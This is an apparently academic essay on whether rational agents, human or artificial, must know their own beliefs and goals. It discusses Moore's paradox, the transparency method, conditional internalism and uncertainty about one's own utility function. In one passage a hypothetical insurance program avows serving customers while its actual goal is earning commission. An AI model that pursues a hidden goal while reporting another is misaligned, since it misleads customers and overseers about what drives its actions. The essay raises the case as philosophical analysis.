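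Suppose the exam gives 1 point for marking a true statement and takes away 9 for marking a false one, and that one of the statements is "It will rain, but I, George, do not believe that it will rain". Let George be 99% sure that it will rain and 97% sure that he doesn't believe it. (These figures are only for illustration, and I treat the two halves as independent.) He should then think that the statement is about 96% likely to be true, so marking it seems to be worth

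$$0.96 \times 1 - 0.04 \times 9 = 0.6 \text{ points.}$$

But with a penalty that heavy, people rarely mark statements they don't believe. If George marks this one, that is strong evidence that he believes both halves, and so believes that it will rain. Say that, given that he marks it, the probability that he doesn't believe in the rain drops from 97% to 10%. Then the statement is only about 10% likely to be true, and marking it is worth

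$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 9 = -8 \text{ points.}$$

Decision theorists call such an act *unratifiable*. Roughly, if you assume that you are going to do it, some other act looks better. To make this precise, let

$$U(B \mid A) = \sum_K Cr(K \mid A)\, v(KB)$$

be the expected utility of doing $B$ on the assumption that you actually do $A$. Here each $K$ is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend on what you do, $Cr$ gives your degrees of belief and $v$ gives the value you place on the results. Then $A$ is unratifiable if there is some option $O$ for which $U(O \mid A) > U(A \mid A)$. On the assumption that George marks the statement, marking it is worth −8 and leaving it blank is worth 0, so marking it is unratifiable.

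Leaving the statement blank is also unratifiable, because if George assumes he will leave it blank, marking it still looks worth about 0.6. But Barnett holds that ratifiability comes in degrees. Leaving the statement blank falls short of ratifiability by 0.6, while marking it falls short by 8, so George should leave it blank. To work this out, he only needs to know what marking a statement normally indicates about the person who marks it. This is third-person evidence, so it is also one way to make Kind's suggestion more specific.

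The explanation assumes that unratifiable acts are to some extent irrational, which is controversial. Barnett supports this assumption with an example that the philosopher Andy Egan made well known. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, is fairly sure he isn't one, and doesn't want to die. But he is also certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Many people think Paul shouldn't press it, although he believes that pressing it would get him what he wants.

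#### When the penalty is small

If a wrong mark instead loses only 1 point, people will mark anything they think more likely than not, so a mark is only weak evidence of belief. Suppose that if George marks the Moorean statement, there is still an 80% probability that he doesn't believe it will rain. The statement is then about 79% likely to be true, and marking it has an expected score of 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 points, so George should mark it. Someone who knew that they believed it would rain would leave it blank, because they would know that the second half was false.

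Barnett also gives a version with umbrellas. A vendor rents out an umbrella that opens only if the customer did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George might well rent one, but a person with introspection who believed it would rain would know that the umbrella would not open.

So George does behave differently from the rest of us, and self-knowledge is useful after all. If this is right, it removes both step 4 and the evolutionary puzzle. On this account, the Moorean sentence misled Shoemaker because it is unusual. It combines a claim about the world and a claim about the speaker in one act, and a mistake in that act has serious consequences.

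### Couldn't George just ask himself whether it will rain?

Shoemaker's defenders can reply by asking why George thinks about his umbrella when he reads "I do not believe that it will rain". According to step 3, he should ask himself whether it will rain, answer yes, and conclude that he believes it will. This is the transparency method, in which you settle a question about your own belief by considering what the belief is about.

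Barnett's cases assume that George can't use this method, because George has no introspection and Barnett counts any distinctive way of knowing your own beliefs as introspection, even if it doesn't involve looking inward. But Shoemaker claims that being rational and having the concept of belief are enough to give George the method. If Shoemaker is right, the George described in the exam case couldn't exist, and we can't learn much from what he would do.

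It is hard to explain why the method is rational, because evidence about rain isn't usually evidence about George. As Smithies sets out the problem, the method amounts to reasoning from "p" to "I believe that p", which is neither deductively nor inductively valid. For example, the premise that Paris has an even number of pigeons doesn't support the conclusion that I believe it does.

The philosopher Alex Byrne answers that this reasoning can't lead to a false conclusion. To infer something from the premise that it will rain, you have to believe that it will rain, so the conclusion "I believe that it will rain" must be true, even if the premise is false. Smithies replies that a method can be safe from error without giving a person any justification. Someone who knew no chemistry but habitually inferred "it is made of H₂O" from "it is water" would always be right without being justified.

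This reply seems less convincing for George than for most of us. The person in the example cannot see that their habit is reliable. George is intelligent and understands belief, so he could work through Byrne's argument and see that this one is reliable. He would then have a good reason to use it, at least if he can think about his own reasoning in this way.

So transparency may well be the best route from rationality to knowledge of one's beliefs. It has limits, though. It gives knowledge only to an agent that has the concept of belief and asks the question. It also tells the agent what it concludes now, which might not be all that it believes. In a variation on Parrott's example, the neighbourhood really was dangerous but has slowly become safe. Asked whether it is unsafe, he would say no, but he still glances over his shoulder and fits extra locks, and Parrott thinks that he may still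 believe it is unsafe. The transparency method would miss that belief. (A perfectly rational agent might not have leftover beliefs of this kind, although Parrott thinks there is some interval even in normal cases of rational belief revision.)

### Is it irrational to be wrong about what you believe?

A more direct argument that rationality requires self-knowledge is that lacking it is itself a kind of incoherence. The three requirements Barnett distinguishes, restated earlier for goals, were originally about belief. Rationality might require anyone who believes p to know that they believe it, to believe that they believe it, or only to avoid believing that they don't.

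The most demanding version of the requirement is that a rational agent must know what it believes. Taken literally, this requires infinitely many beliefs. If you believe p, you must know that you believe p, which means you must also believe that you believe p. You must then know that you have this second belief, and so on. Requiring only higher-order belief, rather than knowledge, leads to the same regress. Restricting the requirement to people who consider whether they believe p avoids it. Barnett doesn't think the regress is a good objection anyway, because logical requirements have the same problem. If rationality requires you to believe everything that follows from what you believe, it also requires infinitely many beliefs.

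Moore's paradox seems to support at least the ban on error. Many philosophers think it is irrational to *believe* a Moorean conjunction, whether or not you say it. If you shouldn't believe "it will rain, but I don't believe that it will", then it seems you shouldn't believe that it will rain while believing that you don't believe it.

The usual explanation of what is wrong with believing the conjunction is that you can foresee that it would be false if you believed it. Barnett replies with the case of Sylvie, who knows that an oracle's past predictions have all come true. Today the oracle predicts that Sylvie will not just now come to believe any new conjunctions. She has excellent evidence both that this is today's prediction and that today's prediction is true. She can also see that if she believed the conjunction of these two claims, it would be false. Barnett thinks she should believe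 it anyway, because her evidence supports it. If she wants only true beliefs, it would be irrational for her to press a button that gave her this one, but considering whether something is true isn't like deciding whether to press a button.

Some readers will not share this intuition and could say that Sylvie may believe each half of the conjunction as long as she doesn't put the halves together. But then George may also believe that it will rain, and believe that he doesn't believe it, as long as he never combines the two. The ban on believing Moorean conjunctions would then not support the ban on being wrong about your own beliefs.

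Smithies agrees with part of this. He points out that if amnesia made Moore forget his own name, he could rationally believe "Moore doesn't believe it's raining, but it is". Believing it would make it false, but he would have no way of telling. So a belief that is made false by having it is irrational only if the person can know that they have it. More generally, Smithies thinks we can't explain why Moorean beliefs are irrational unless we assume that rational people can know what they believe.

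Smithies and Barnett therefore more or less agree that if rationality doesn't provide self-knowledge, a Moorean belief need not be irrational. Smithies is sure that Moorean beliefs are irrational, so he concludes that rationality requires self-knowledge. Barnett isn't sure that they are, so he sees no reason to draw that conclusion. The absurdity of *saying* a Moorean sentence doesn't show which of them is right, since Barnett can explain it by ratifiability.

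#### Self-knowledge as an ideal

Smithies also proposes that if you believe it will rain, your believing it is itself a reason to think that you believe it. You don't need to observe yourself or make an inference. This reason can't mislead you, because you have it only if you have the belief. On this theory, an agent that considered the question and responded perfectly to all of its reasons would never be wrong about what it believes.

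On this theory, a person can have good evidence for a Moorean conjunction but cannot use it. Suppose the forecast is for rain and you don't yet believe that it will rain. Your evidence then supports "it will rain, but I don't believe it". Once the forecast convinces you, you lose your evidence that you don't believe it will rain. Smithies calls such evidence "finkish".

One objection is that people do get misleading evidence about their beliefs. Smithies considers someone who knows he is an addict but has repressed this so thoroughly that it no longer affects what he does. It might seem rational for him to believe that he doesn't believe he is an addict. Smithies answers by comparing self-knowledge with knowledge of logic. Our best formal theories of rationality imply that a rational agent is certain of every logical truth. Humans can't be, so someone who hears from expert logicians that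 a valid proof is invalid may be reasonable to doubt it. Smithies concludes that there are two standards of rationality, an ideal one that ignores human limits and a non-ideal one that takes them into account. The addict can meet the non-ideal standard, but he still falls short of the ideal one.

The question here is about ideal rationality, so it is no objection to Smithies that humans often fall short of it. But the comparison with logic is less helpful than it looks, because the probability axioms require a coherent agent to be certain of every logical truth, but don't require an agent that believes it will rain to be certain that it has this belief. To get perfect self-knowledge as well, we need Smithies's claim that having a belief gives an agent a reason to believe that it has that belief. His main argument for this claim is that it explains why Moorean beliefs are irrational, and Barnett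 denies that such beliefs must be irrational.

### A fading belief

A further argument against requiring a rational agent to know its own beliefs applies even to an agent that can introspect. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it obtains, you are in a position to know that it obtains. He argues that almost no condition is luminous.

Suppose an agent counts as believing that it will rain as long as its confidence in rain is at least 90%. Its confidence starts at 95% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a minute as the sky clears. It can tell how confident it is, but only to within about one point. After fifty minutes its confidence is exactly 90%, so it still believes that it will rain. If it considers whether it has this belief, it thinks "I believe that it will rain", and this is true. A minute later its confidence is 89.9%, so it no longer has the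 belief. But it can't tell the difference, so it still thinks "I believe that it will rain", which is now false.

If you know something, you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. At minute fifty, the agent could easily have been wrong about whether it believes that it will rain, because a minute later it would still have thought it had this belief when it no longer did. So at minute fifty the agent believes that it will rain but is not in a position to know that it believes this.

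If rationality can't require the impossible, it can't require this agent to know that it believes in the rain at minute fifty. But as Barnett points out, it could still require the agent to *believe* that it does, and the agent meets that requirement. Rationality often seems to require beliefs that don't amount to knowledge. Someone who drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one should believe that it's a barn, but arguably doesn't know it, because they would have thought the same about any of the fakes. The anti-luminosity argument therefore threatens the knowledge requirement but not the other two.

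At minute fifty-one the agent makes a different sort of mistake, because it now thinks it has a belief that it lacks. None of Barnett's three requirements rules this out, since they all concern people who do believe p. Smithies does rule it out, because he holds that if a rational agent believes that it believes p, then it does believe p. He would presumably have to say that an ideal agent can detect any change in its confidence, however small. A program that stored its confidence as a number, and could read that number exactly, would not make this mistake. But that would be because of how its designers built it, since the axioms of coherence don't give an agent the ability to read its own memory.

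### What has been shown for beliefs

Shoemaker's argument shows that a rational agent will normally avoid saying "p, but I don't believe that p", even without introspection, but it doesn't show that such an agent must know what it believes. Barnett's George is wrong about his own beliefs even though he conforms to the familiar norms of consistency, evidence and expected utility, and we can work out what he would do without running into any obvious contradiction.

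Barnett does not conclude that self-blindness is possible, since George could be breaking a separate norm of rationality. But that norm would need its own justification. If the norm is simply to know what you believe, then it is true by definition that ideally rational agents know their beliefs. Smithies's theory avoids this problem because it derives self-knowledge from a general demand to respond to one's reasons. Anyone who accepts his account of those reasons should accept that an ideally rational agent will be right about what it believes, provided it has the concept of belief and considers the question.

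Coherence alone does not entail any of the three requirements. An agent that also understands what beliefs are and can use the transparency method can usually find out what it believes by asking about the world. It is less obvious what it could ask about the world to find out what it wants.

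## Whether that argument extends from beliefs to goals

An agent can learn whether it believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain. To learn what it wants the same way, it would need a question about the world to which its answer matches its wants as closely as its answer to "Will it rain?" matches its belief about rain. Philosophers who have looked for such a question mostly write about desires. *Judgment Internalism* takes a desire to be a state of being motivated to bring about an outcome, which can lead to action when combined with beliefs about how to achieve that outcome. An operative goal is a desire in this sense, so an argument that rational agents know all their desires would also cover operative goals.

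### Finding out what you want by asking what is good

The usual proposal is to replace "Do I want this?" with "Is this good?" *Judgment Internalism* gives the example of a hotel breakfast with fruit, cereal, toast and porridge. You consider how healthy, filling and tasty each option is. If you notice that the fruit is healthy, you learn only that you believe it's healthy. To learn what you want, you also have to ask which option would be best overall. If you decide on toast, you conclude that you want toast most. If porridge seems good but not as good, you conclude that you want it too, but less.

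It is harder to explain why this works for desires than for beliefs. As Byrne pointed out, you can't reason from "p" to "I believe that p" without already believing p. The matching rule for desires is "if S is good, believe that you desire S". To follow it, you have to judge that S is good, which isn't obviously the same as desiring S. If you can judge that S is good without desiring it, the rule can lead you to a false belief about what you desire.

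The philosopher Jordi Fernández thinks you can know what you want from whatever gives rise to the desire, as long as the two reliably go together. Hunger, for example, makes you want to eat, and you can also treat it as grounds for believing that you want to eat. A judgement that something is good can work the same way. Similarly, a low battery reading might cause a robot both to plan to recharge and to believe that it wants to recharge. But the robot would be just as coherent if the reading caused only the plan.

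Fewer philosophers accept the transparency method for desires than for beliefs. Andreotta (2020), in *Extending the Transparency Method beyond Belief*, calls this the Generality Problem and proposes a solution. Lauren Ashwell objects in *Projection, Desire, and Transparency* that we can make the relevant judgements about the world without it seeming to us that we have the desire. She suggests that desires instead show up in how we experience the world, perhaps as when a cake looks tempting. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, replies that the accounts by Byrne, Ashwell and Richard Moran each fail either to explain our authority about our desires or to be outward-looking.

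One could also ask a narrower question than "Is this good?" In *Knowing what you Want*, Marcus considers a hungry person who reads a menu to find out what they want, ignoring price and nutrition and thinking only about what would be satisfying to eat. This seems like a better guide to what the person wants than a judgement about what is best overall. But Marcus is writing about desires connected to the prospect of pleasure. An artificial agent that feels no pleasure could not use this question. It also could not notice that a cake looks tempting unless its goals affected how it perceives cakes.

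### "It's good, but I don't want it"

Shoemaker's argument about George assumes that any rational person can see it is improper to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". To extend the argument to goals, we need a sentence about wanting that is just as improper. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes on Shoemaker, suggests several candidates.

One of them is roughly "It would be best if I went for a run, but I don't want to". This is the one that matters for the transparency method, and it seems fine. People say it sincerely, and someone who does may be lazy but isn't confused about what she wants. Unlike the sentence about rain, it can still be true when the speaker believes it.

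"Please close the window, but I don't want you to" sounds much worse. However, this seems to be because the second half makes people less likely to close the window, which defeats the purpose of the request. A self-blind agent trying to get the window closed could see this, so it would leave out the second half whether or not it knew what it wanted. The oddness disappears when the speaker has another reason to make the request. A receptionist might say, "Please sign the visitors' book. I don't particularly want you to, but it's the rule."

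A third candidate is "I'll be there, but I don't intend to be there". This would be absurd as a promise, but it makes sense as a prediction by someone the police are about to take there by force.

So the George argument has no equally strong premise in the case of desires. Suppose George does want to give money to charity, but the evidence of his behaviour misleads him into thinking that he doesn't, and he has no reason to suspect the mistake. He can say "Giving would be good, but I don't want to", and nobody will think he is irrational or find the remark strange.

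### Would a link between judging and wanting help?

The sentence about the run would be more troubling if rational people always wanted what they judged to be good. *Judgment Internalism* defends a principle of this kind, *conditional internalism*, on which someone who judges that something is good either has at least some direct desire for it or is practically irrational, for example through weakness of will or depression. If this principle is right, the person on the sofa either has some desire to run or is not fully rational.

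Externalists deny this. They think that whether a person's value judgements come with desires always depends on some further fact about that person, and they point to amoral and listless people who seem to judge that things are good without wanting them. They also cite Saint Augustine, who confessed to stealing pears because it was bad to do so. According to externalists, he judged that stealing was bad and had no desire to refrain. Internalists reply that he must have had some desire to refrain, since otherwise the forbidden fruit would not have been so tempting. *Judgment Internalism* grants that neither side can settle the dispute by citing such cases.

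Suppose conditional internalism is true. It doesn't mention self-knowledge, so we could add it to the norms of rationality without making it true by definition that rational agents know their goals. But the principle guarantees only that a rational agent wants what it judges good. The agent could still want things it doesn't judge good, and it wouldn't discover those desires by asking what is good. For example, a smoker might want a cigarette but see nothing good about it. To rule out such cases, we would have to add that rational agents want only what they judge good.

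The principle also guarantees only that a rational agent has some desire, however weak, for what it judges best. Someone who judges that toast is best could satisfy the principle by wanting toast a little and porridge a lot. He would then wrongly conclude that he wants toast most, and would choose the porridge. So we would have to add that a rational agent wants things more the better it judges them to be.

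These further norms would make the transparency method reliable for any agent that used it, but they may not be norms of rationality. *Judgment Internalism* argues for conditional internalism as the best explanation of how people can learn their desires by asking what is good. If that explanation is right, value judgements should match desires in rational agents generally. But if they match in people because of human biology or culture, we can't expect the same of a machine.

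The paper objects that externalists have not specified the biological or cultural facts. It also considers the suggestion that people come to want whatever they judge to be good because they have a standing desire to bring about good outcomes, whatever those are. Suppose Daniel has this standing desire. He could easily have lacked it and still used the transparency method, and he would then have been wrong about his desires without noticing. So even if his beliefs about his desires are true, they seem too lucky to be knowledge, unless he has some other way to know that he has the standing desire.

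This objection is weaker for an artificial agent. If its designers built the standing desire into the core of its program, the agent could not easily have lacked that desire, so its beliefs about its desires might well be knowledge. But it would have this knowledge because of how its designers built it, not because it is rational.

It is also unclear what an artificial agent means by "good". An agent that wants only paperclips and has read a lot of moral philosophy might correctly judge that feeding the hungry is good and have no desire to do it. This doesn't violate any axiom of coherence. An internalist has to say that the agent is irrational for some other reason, or that its judgement isn't genuine.

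The philosopher Michael Smith holds that value judgements are beliefs about what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to bring about. On that view, the agent has to work out what it would want if it were fully rational. Unless all fully rational agents want the same things, the answer is likely to depend on what it wants now, which is what it was trying to find out. The other main view is that value judgements are themselves a kind of desire. An agent that wants paperclips then already judges that they are good, and it can learn its goal if it can put that judgement into words. This is the most favourable case for the transparency method, although an agent could have the desire without being able to put it into words.

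### Committing oneself to a goal

Moran thinks that someone who asks "What do I want?" is often deciding something, whereas we have so far assumed that they are trying to discover something. According to *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), his central contention is that we characteristically settle questions about our attitudes by considering what those attitudes ought to be.

In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler explains this with Moran's example of a gambler who has concluded that he should quit. The gambler could study his own psychology to try to predict whether he will, but Moran thinks he would then have stopped treating the decision as his to make. *Avowing* "I will quit", in Moran's sense, goes beyond reporting or predicting it, because the gambler commits himself to quitting for reasons he accepts. Other people can then criticise him if he goes on gambling.

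McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, calls this "maker's knowledge". We have authority about our own minds because we help to make them what we say they are. When someone asks what we think or want, we consider what we ought to think or want and commit ourselves to living accordingly. If our conduct doesn't match, we can change it, explain it, apologise, or take back what we said.

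This kind of authority is different from accurate information. McGeer reports Moran's thought experiment about a woman who has complete and infallible access to the contents of her own mind but can't affect any of them. She is like a telepath reading somebody else's thoughts. An artificial agent that could read its own memory perfectly might be in the same position, knowing its operative goal but having no authority over it.

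*Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (Bilgrami 2010) gives an account on which an agent could also have the authority without the knowledge. Bilgrami thinks the word "desire" is ambiguous. A desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition to behave in certain ways, or a commitment, which is more like thinking that one ought to smoke. Failing to act on a disposition in suitable conditions casts doubt on whether you have it. But you can break a commitment often and still have it, as long as you are prepared to accept criticism for your failures and to try to do better.

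Bilgrami argues that we can't be wrong when we believe we have a commitment. The speaker's readiness to accept criticism and try to do better makes an avowal of a commitment sincere. That same readiness is what it takes to have the commitment, so a sincere avowal is always true.

Bilgrami argues that this leaves room for self-deception, though it might seem not to. He discusses a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is very anxious about it. He says that she really does believe her health is fine, but that she also believes she is or might be sick, and doesn't know she has this second belief.

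Suppose a program recommends insurance policies and sincerely says that its goal is to find the right policy for each customer. When someone points out a bad recommendation, it accepts the criticism and tries to do better. But the commission on each policy drives its recommendations, and the program has no belief about this. On Bilgrami's account, the program does have the goal it avows, because it has the commitment. Its operative goal is still to earn commission, and its authority about its commitments does not help it discover this. Bilgrami says explicitly that authority holds only for commitments, not for dispositions.

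Bilgrami does make a different claim that covers some dispositions. He thinks we are justified in resenting what an agent does only if the agent knows the desires and beliefs behind it. The philosopher Krista Lawlor objected that when a self-deceived person harms someone out of spite, we blame that person for the spite as well as for not knowing about the harm. Bilgrami replies that people do react this way but aren't justified in doing so.

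Even if Bilgrami is right about resentment, an agent might still fail to know its operative goal. If the insurance program didn't know it was pursuing commission, his view would imply only that we shouldn't resent it for doing so. The program could still be coherent and very good at earning commission.

A better reply is that commitments can change operative goals. If the program is good at regulating its own conduct, it will gradually stop favouring policies with high commissions, and what it says about its goal will become true in both senses. McGeer's account makes such self-regulation central, and it may be how people come to have many of the goals they say they have. But self-regulation only works if something motivates the agent to match its conduct to its words. If the agent's operative goal is to earn commission, an honest effort to help customers wastes money. So an agent that chose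 by expected utility would regulate itself only so far as that served its operative goal, for example by keeping customers from leaving.

### Revising goals that conflict

The last way to extend the argument starts from the fact that rational agents change their minds. In Shoemaker's version, as presented in MIT's notes, a rational creature revises its attitudes in response to new experience to make them more consistent and coherent. To eliminate inconsistencies rationally, it has to know what its attitudes are, so it can't be self-blind. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* adds a reason to think revision requires this knowledge. When it isn't obvious how new evidence should change our beliefs, we have to evaluate arguments, and which arguments are relevant depends on what we already believe.

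If the argument works for beliefs, it might also work for goals. For example, a robot that carries blood samples across a hospital at night might have two goals, to reach the laboratory quickly and to avoid waking patients. It can go through a ward or around it. Its planner gives each route penalty points for time and noise, then picks the route with the lower total. Each minute adds 1 point if the sample is routine and 2 if it is urgent.

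| Route | Minutes | Noise | Cost if routine | Cost if urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Around the ward | 10 | 1 | 11 | 21 |

The robot takes routine samples around the ward and urgent ones through it. If it learns on the way that a routine sample is urgent, it changes its plan. It has resolved a conflict between its goals and responded sensibly to new evidence, but all its beliefs are about samples, routes and noise, and none are about its goals.

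This illustrates the main objection to Shoemaker's argument, that revision could happen automatically, below the level of belief. The objection appears in MIT's notes, and the philosopher Hilary Kornblith has made a similar one. It seems especially strong for ideally coherent agents, because an agent with complete and coherent preferences already has an answer for every trade-off and so has no conflicts left to resolve. One could say that the robot has a single utility function, with terms for time and noise, rather than two conflicting goals.

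#### Acts aimed at resolving a conflict

MIT's notes give a reply on Shoemaker's behalf. Even if revision itself is automatic, agents sometimes act to resolve an inconsistency, such as by running another experiment. According to this reply, only beliefs about one's own attitudes could make sense of these actions.

But the robot could do something like this without any such beliefs. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sample is urgent. Each route then has an expected cost of 16. If it phones a nurse first and learns whether the sample is urgent, it can take the better route in either case, and the expected cost is

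$$0.5 \times 18 + 0.5 \times 11 = 14.5.$$

So the robot should call if calling costs less than 1.5. It has a reason to call because it doesn't know whether the sample is urgent, which is a fact about the sample.

Shoemaker could answer that this robot is uncertain about the world, and that he had in mind conflicts among an agent's own attitudes. Suppose instead that the engineers forgot to put speed and noise on a common scale. One part of the planner ranks routes by speed and another by noise, and the robot has no rule for combining the rankings, so its preferences are incomplete. It might deliberate like this: "I'm trying to be quick and I'm trying to be quiet, and tonight I can't do both. I'm trying to be quick because samples spoil after half an hour. By either route I'll be there in ten minutes, so I'll go around."

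This reasoning contains several beliefs about the robot's own goals, but it isn't clear that the robot needs them. It could have deliberated about what to do without mentioning its goals, by reasoning that samples spoil after half an hour, that either route takes ten minutes at most, that patients need their sleep, and that it would therefore be best to go around.

It is harder for the robot to avoid thinking about itself when the conflict disrupts its behaviour. If it kept setting off towards the ward and turning back at the door, it could ask an engineer which of its two goals should give way. Asking this would make little sense unless the robot believed that it had two goals and that they were interfering with each other. Shoemaker seems to be right about this case. However, the robot could have worked out that it has two goals by noticing that it kept turning around, as an engineer would.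 George could have this sort of self-knowledge too. And a robot with coherent preferences would not have got stuck at the door.

#### Critical reasoning

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives a more ambitious version of the argument. As Gertler reconstructs it, rational agents are obligated to satisfy certain norms, such as the norm that their beliefs should conform to their evidence. To satisfy some of these norms, they have to reason critically about their attitudes, which requires being able to know what those attitudes are. Nobody is obligated to do something they can't do. So rational agents can know their own attitudes.

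The conclusion is only about what agents can know, not what they do know. One could also run the argument in reverse and conclude that an agent that can't know its own attitudes has no obligation to reason critically about them. Burge himself ties the relevant norms to how you should change your attitudes once you have reflected on them. The hospital robot never reflects on its attitudes, so it would not violate those norms.

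Burge also thinks that critical reasoners' knowledge of their own attitudes can't rest only on observation. His example is a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that the evidence is weak, but his belief persists, and he has to look for a way to get rid of it. Burge doesn't count this as critical reasoning, because he thinks that in critical reasoning, realising that a belief lacks support removes it immediately.

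Gertler rejects this conclusion by comparing two jurors. Each imagines the defendant, notices that he seems guilty, and infers "I believe that he is guilty". Each then sees that the evidence is weak. One juror immediately stops believing that he is guilty. The other has to keep imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime until the belief fades. They learned about their belief in the same way, so the difference must lie in how their reasons affect the belief. Gertler compares the second juror to Sebastian Gallegos, a marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before the injury, he could just raise his arm, but to bend his prosthetic elbow he had to think about contracting a biceps that he no longer had.

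If Gertler is right, critical reasoning doesn't require a special kind of self-knowledge. An agent could learn about its attitudes from an internal monitor, as long as its conclusions then directly affected those attitudes. Gertler notes that the philosopher David Armstrong, who thought we know our minds through a self-scanning process in the brain, could agree that every rational thinker is capable of self-knowledge. He would say that we don't count a thinker as rational unless its scanner works. But if that is the only reason rational thinkers must be capable of self-knowledge, engineers could still build an agent without the scanner. The agent wouldn't be rational in Armstrong's sense, but it might be perfectly coherent.

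The argument is in any case weaker for goals than for beliefs because, as Gertler says, it is unclear what would count as an appropriate reason for an intention, and whether there is an objective standard. The robot can criticise its goal of being quick, because it has that goal only to stop samples from spoiling. If it cared about speed for its own sake, no evidence about samples would count against that goal. So critical reasoning gives an agent less reason to examine its ultimate goals, which are the ones we most want it to know.

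### What an artificial agent would need

To let the hospital robot use the transparency method, engineers would have to give it the concept of wanting and the ability to make value judgements that it can reason from. They would also have to ensure that these judgements match what guides its planner. The simplest way would be to use the same scoring routine for both, so that the robot judges whether a quiet ward is good using the weights that determine its routes. If they instead trained a separate component to answer questions about value, perhaps from textbooks on medical ethics, the robot might say that patients' sleep is very important while its planner gave noise almost no weight.

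The robot would have commitments only if it could recognise when its conduct falls short of what it has avowed, accept criticism for this, and try to do better. A program that only prints "I am committed to patients' sleep" does none of these things. For the robot's avowals to be true of its operative goal as well, its attempts to do better would have to change how the planner weighs noise.

To resolve conflicts by thinking about its own goals, the robot would need to represent them as goals and not only as weights in a formula. It would also need to think of them as its own, since a conflict between two other robots' goals gives it no reason to change its plans. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs argues that suitably connected agents could do this with the concept "we" instead of "I", and suggests that this bears on artificial intelligences whose boundaries are more fluid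 than ours. If ten robots shared a planner, it might be enough for them to think "we are trying to keep the ward quiet", even if none of them knew which robot it was.

Finally, the robot would need some question about its goals that its planner hadn't already settled. If the weights were fixed, it would have nothing to deliberate about, but its designers could instead make it uncertain about what the weights should be.

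## Rational agents that are uncertain about their own utility function

Suppose the engineers give the hospital robot two candidate utility functions and tell it that one of them is its own. Both subtract one point for each minute that a routine sample takes. One candidate gives noise its full weight, so the robot loses 14 points on the route through the ward and 11 on the route around it. The other gives noise half that weight, so the robot loses 9 points going through the ward and 10.5 going around it. The robot can't tell which candidate is its own, and it assigns a probability of 40% to the full-weight candidate and 60% to the half-weight one.

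An agent's uncertainty about its own utility function can be coherent, because the probability axioms don't restrict what its hypotheses are about. The agent can assign a probability of 40% to "my utility function gives noise its full weight", just as it can to "it is raining".

The robot can also act on these beliefs. If $EU_i(A)$ is the expected utility of act $A$ according to candidate $u_i$, it can choose the act with the highest value of

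$$EEU(A) = \sum_i P(u_i)\,EU_i(A).$$

Boutilier (2003) calls this quantity expected expected utility. He was writing about software that has to guess a user's utility function, but the arithmetic is the same when the agent is guessing its own. The expected cost is $0.4 \times 14 + 0.6 \times 9 = 11$ for going through the ward and $0.4 \times 11 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.7$ for going around it, so the robot goes around.

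### Knowing one's own type

Game theorists usually assume that players know their own utility functions. In the 1960s John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games whose players don't know one another's payoffs. Each player has a randomly drawn *type*, which represents everything it privately knows, normally including its own payoffs. Players learn their own types but have only probabilities for the others. In an auction, you might know that a painting is worth £500 to you and think it is worth between £300 and £700 to me.

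Harsanyi did not prove that players know their own payoffs. It is part of how one sets up the game. A game theorist could equally let chance draw your payoffs, give you only a rough hint about them, and then work out your best strategy. (Strictly speaking, the hint would then be your type, since a type is whatever a player knows. You would still know your type, but you would no longer know your payoffs.)

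Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, make the same choice explicit in a different kind of model. Their agent acts on a network of causes and effects in which its own utility is one of the variables. Each action has a list of variables that the agent observes afterwards. They say it is perhaps reasonable to assume that utility is always on the list, but that nothing later in the paper requires this. The agent could therefore receive a lot of utility without finding out.

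### Uncertainty about future tastes

Economists have a well-developed theory of people who don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among menus, from which a person later picks one item. Suppose Maria is booking a restaurant for tomorrow. One serves only fish, another only steak, and a third serves both. If she knew what she would want, the third restaurant would be no better than the one serving that dish. But she might strictly prefer the third to each of the others. Kreps showed that, given some further conditions, such preferences are what we would expect from someone who is uncertain about her future tastes.

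For example, suppose she is equally likely to be in either of two moods. In one, fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4. In the other, fish is worth 2 and steak 8. We can then value a menu $M$ by

$$V(M) = \sum_s P(s)\,\max_{x \in M} u(x, s),$$

where $s$ is the mood and $x$ is a dish. The fish restaurant and the steak restaurant are each worth 6, and the restaurant with both is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9$.

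If we take this description literally, Maria knows which moods are possible, how likely each is, and what she would want in each. She doesn't know which mood she will be in, but she will know when she orders. However, Kreps's result says only that she chooses *as if* all this were true. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, strengthened it by enriching the set of things the agent chooses among, and their agent also acts as if she had coherent beliefs about her possible future preferences. (They allow for people who would rather have fewer options too, such as a dieter who picks a restaurant with no desserts.)

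Such beliefs are hard to recover from choices. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that the standard versions of the theory can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them. The drinks robot couldn't tell from its choices whether it expected a lot of rain or cared a lot about what happened when it rained.

She could also be wrong about what she will want. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, Ahn and Sarver combine the choice of a menu with the later choice from it, and work out when the agent correctly anticipates her later choices. Orderly preferences among menus don't guarantee that she does. Someone could have perfectly orderly preferences among restaurants and always pay extra for the one with steak, but always order fish once she is there.

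### Learning about oneself from one's choices

Maria is unsure only about what she will want later. The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec developed a model of *self-signalling*, in which people are unsure of their motives at the moment they act on them. An act has its ordinary consequences and also gives people evidence of what they are like. They value good news about themselves and take it into account when they choose.

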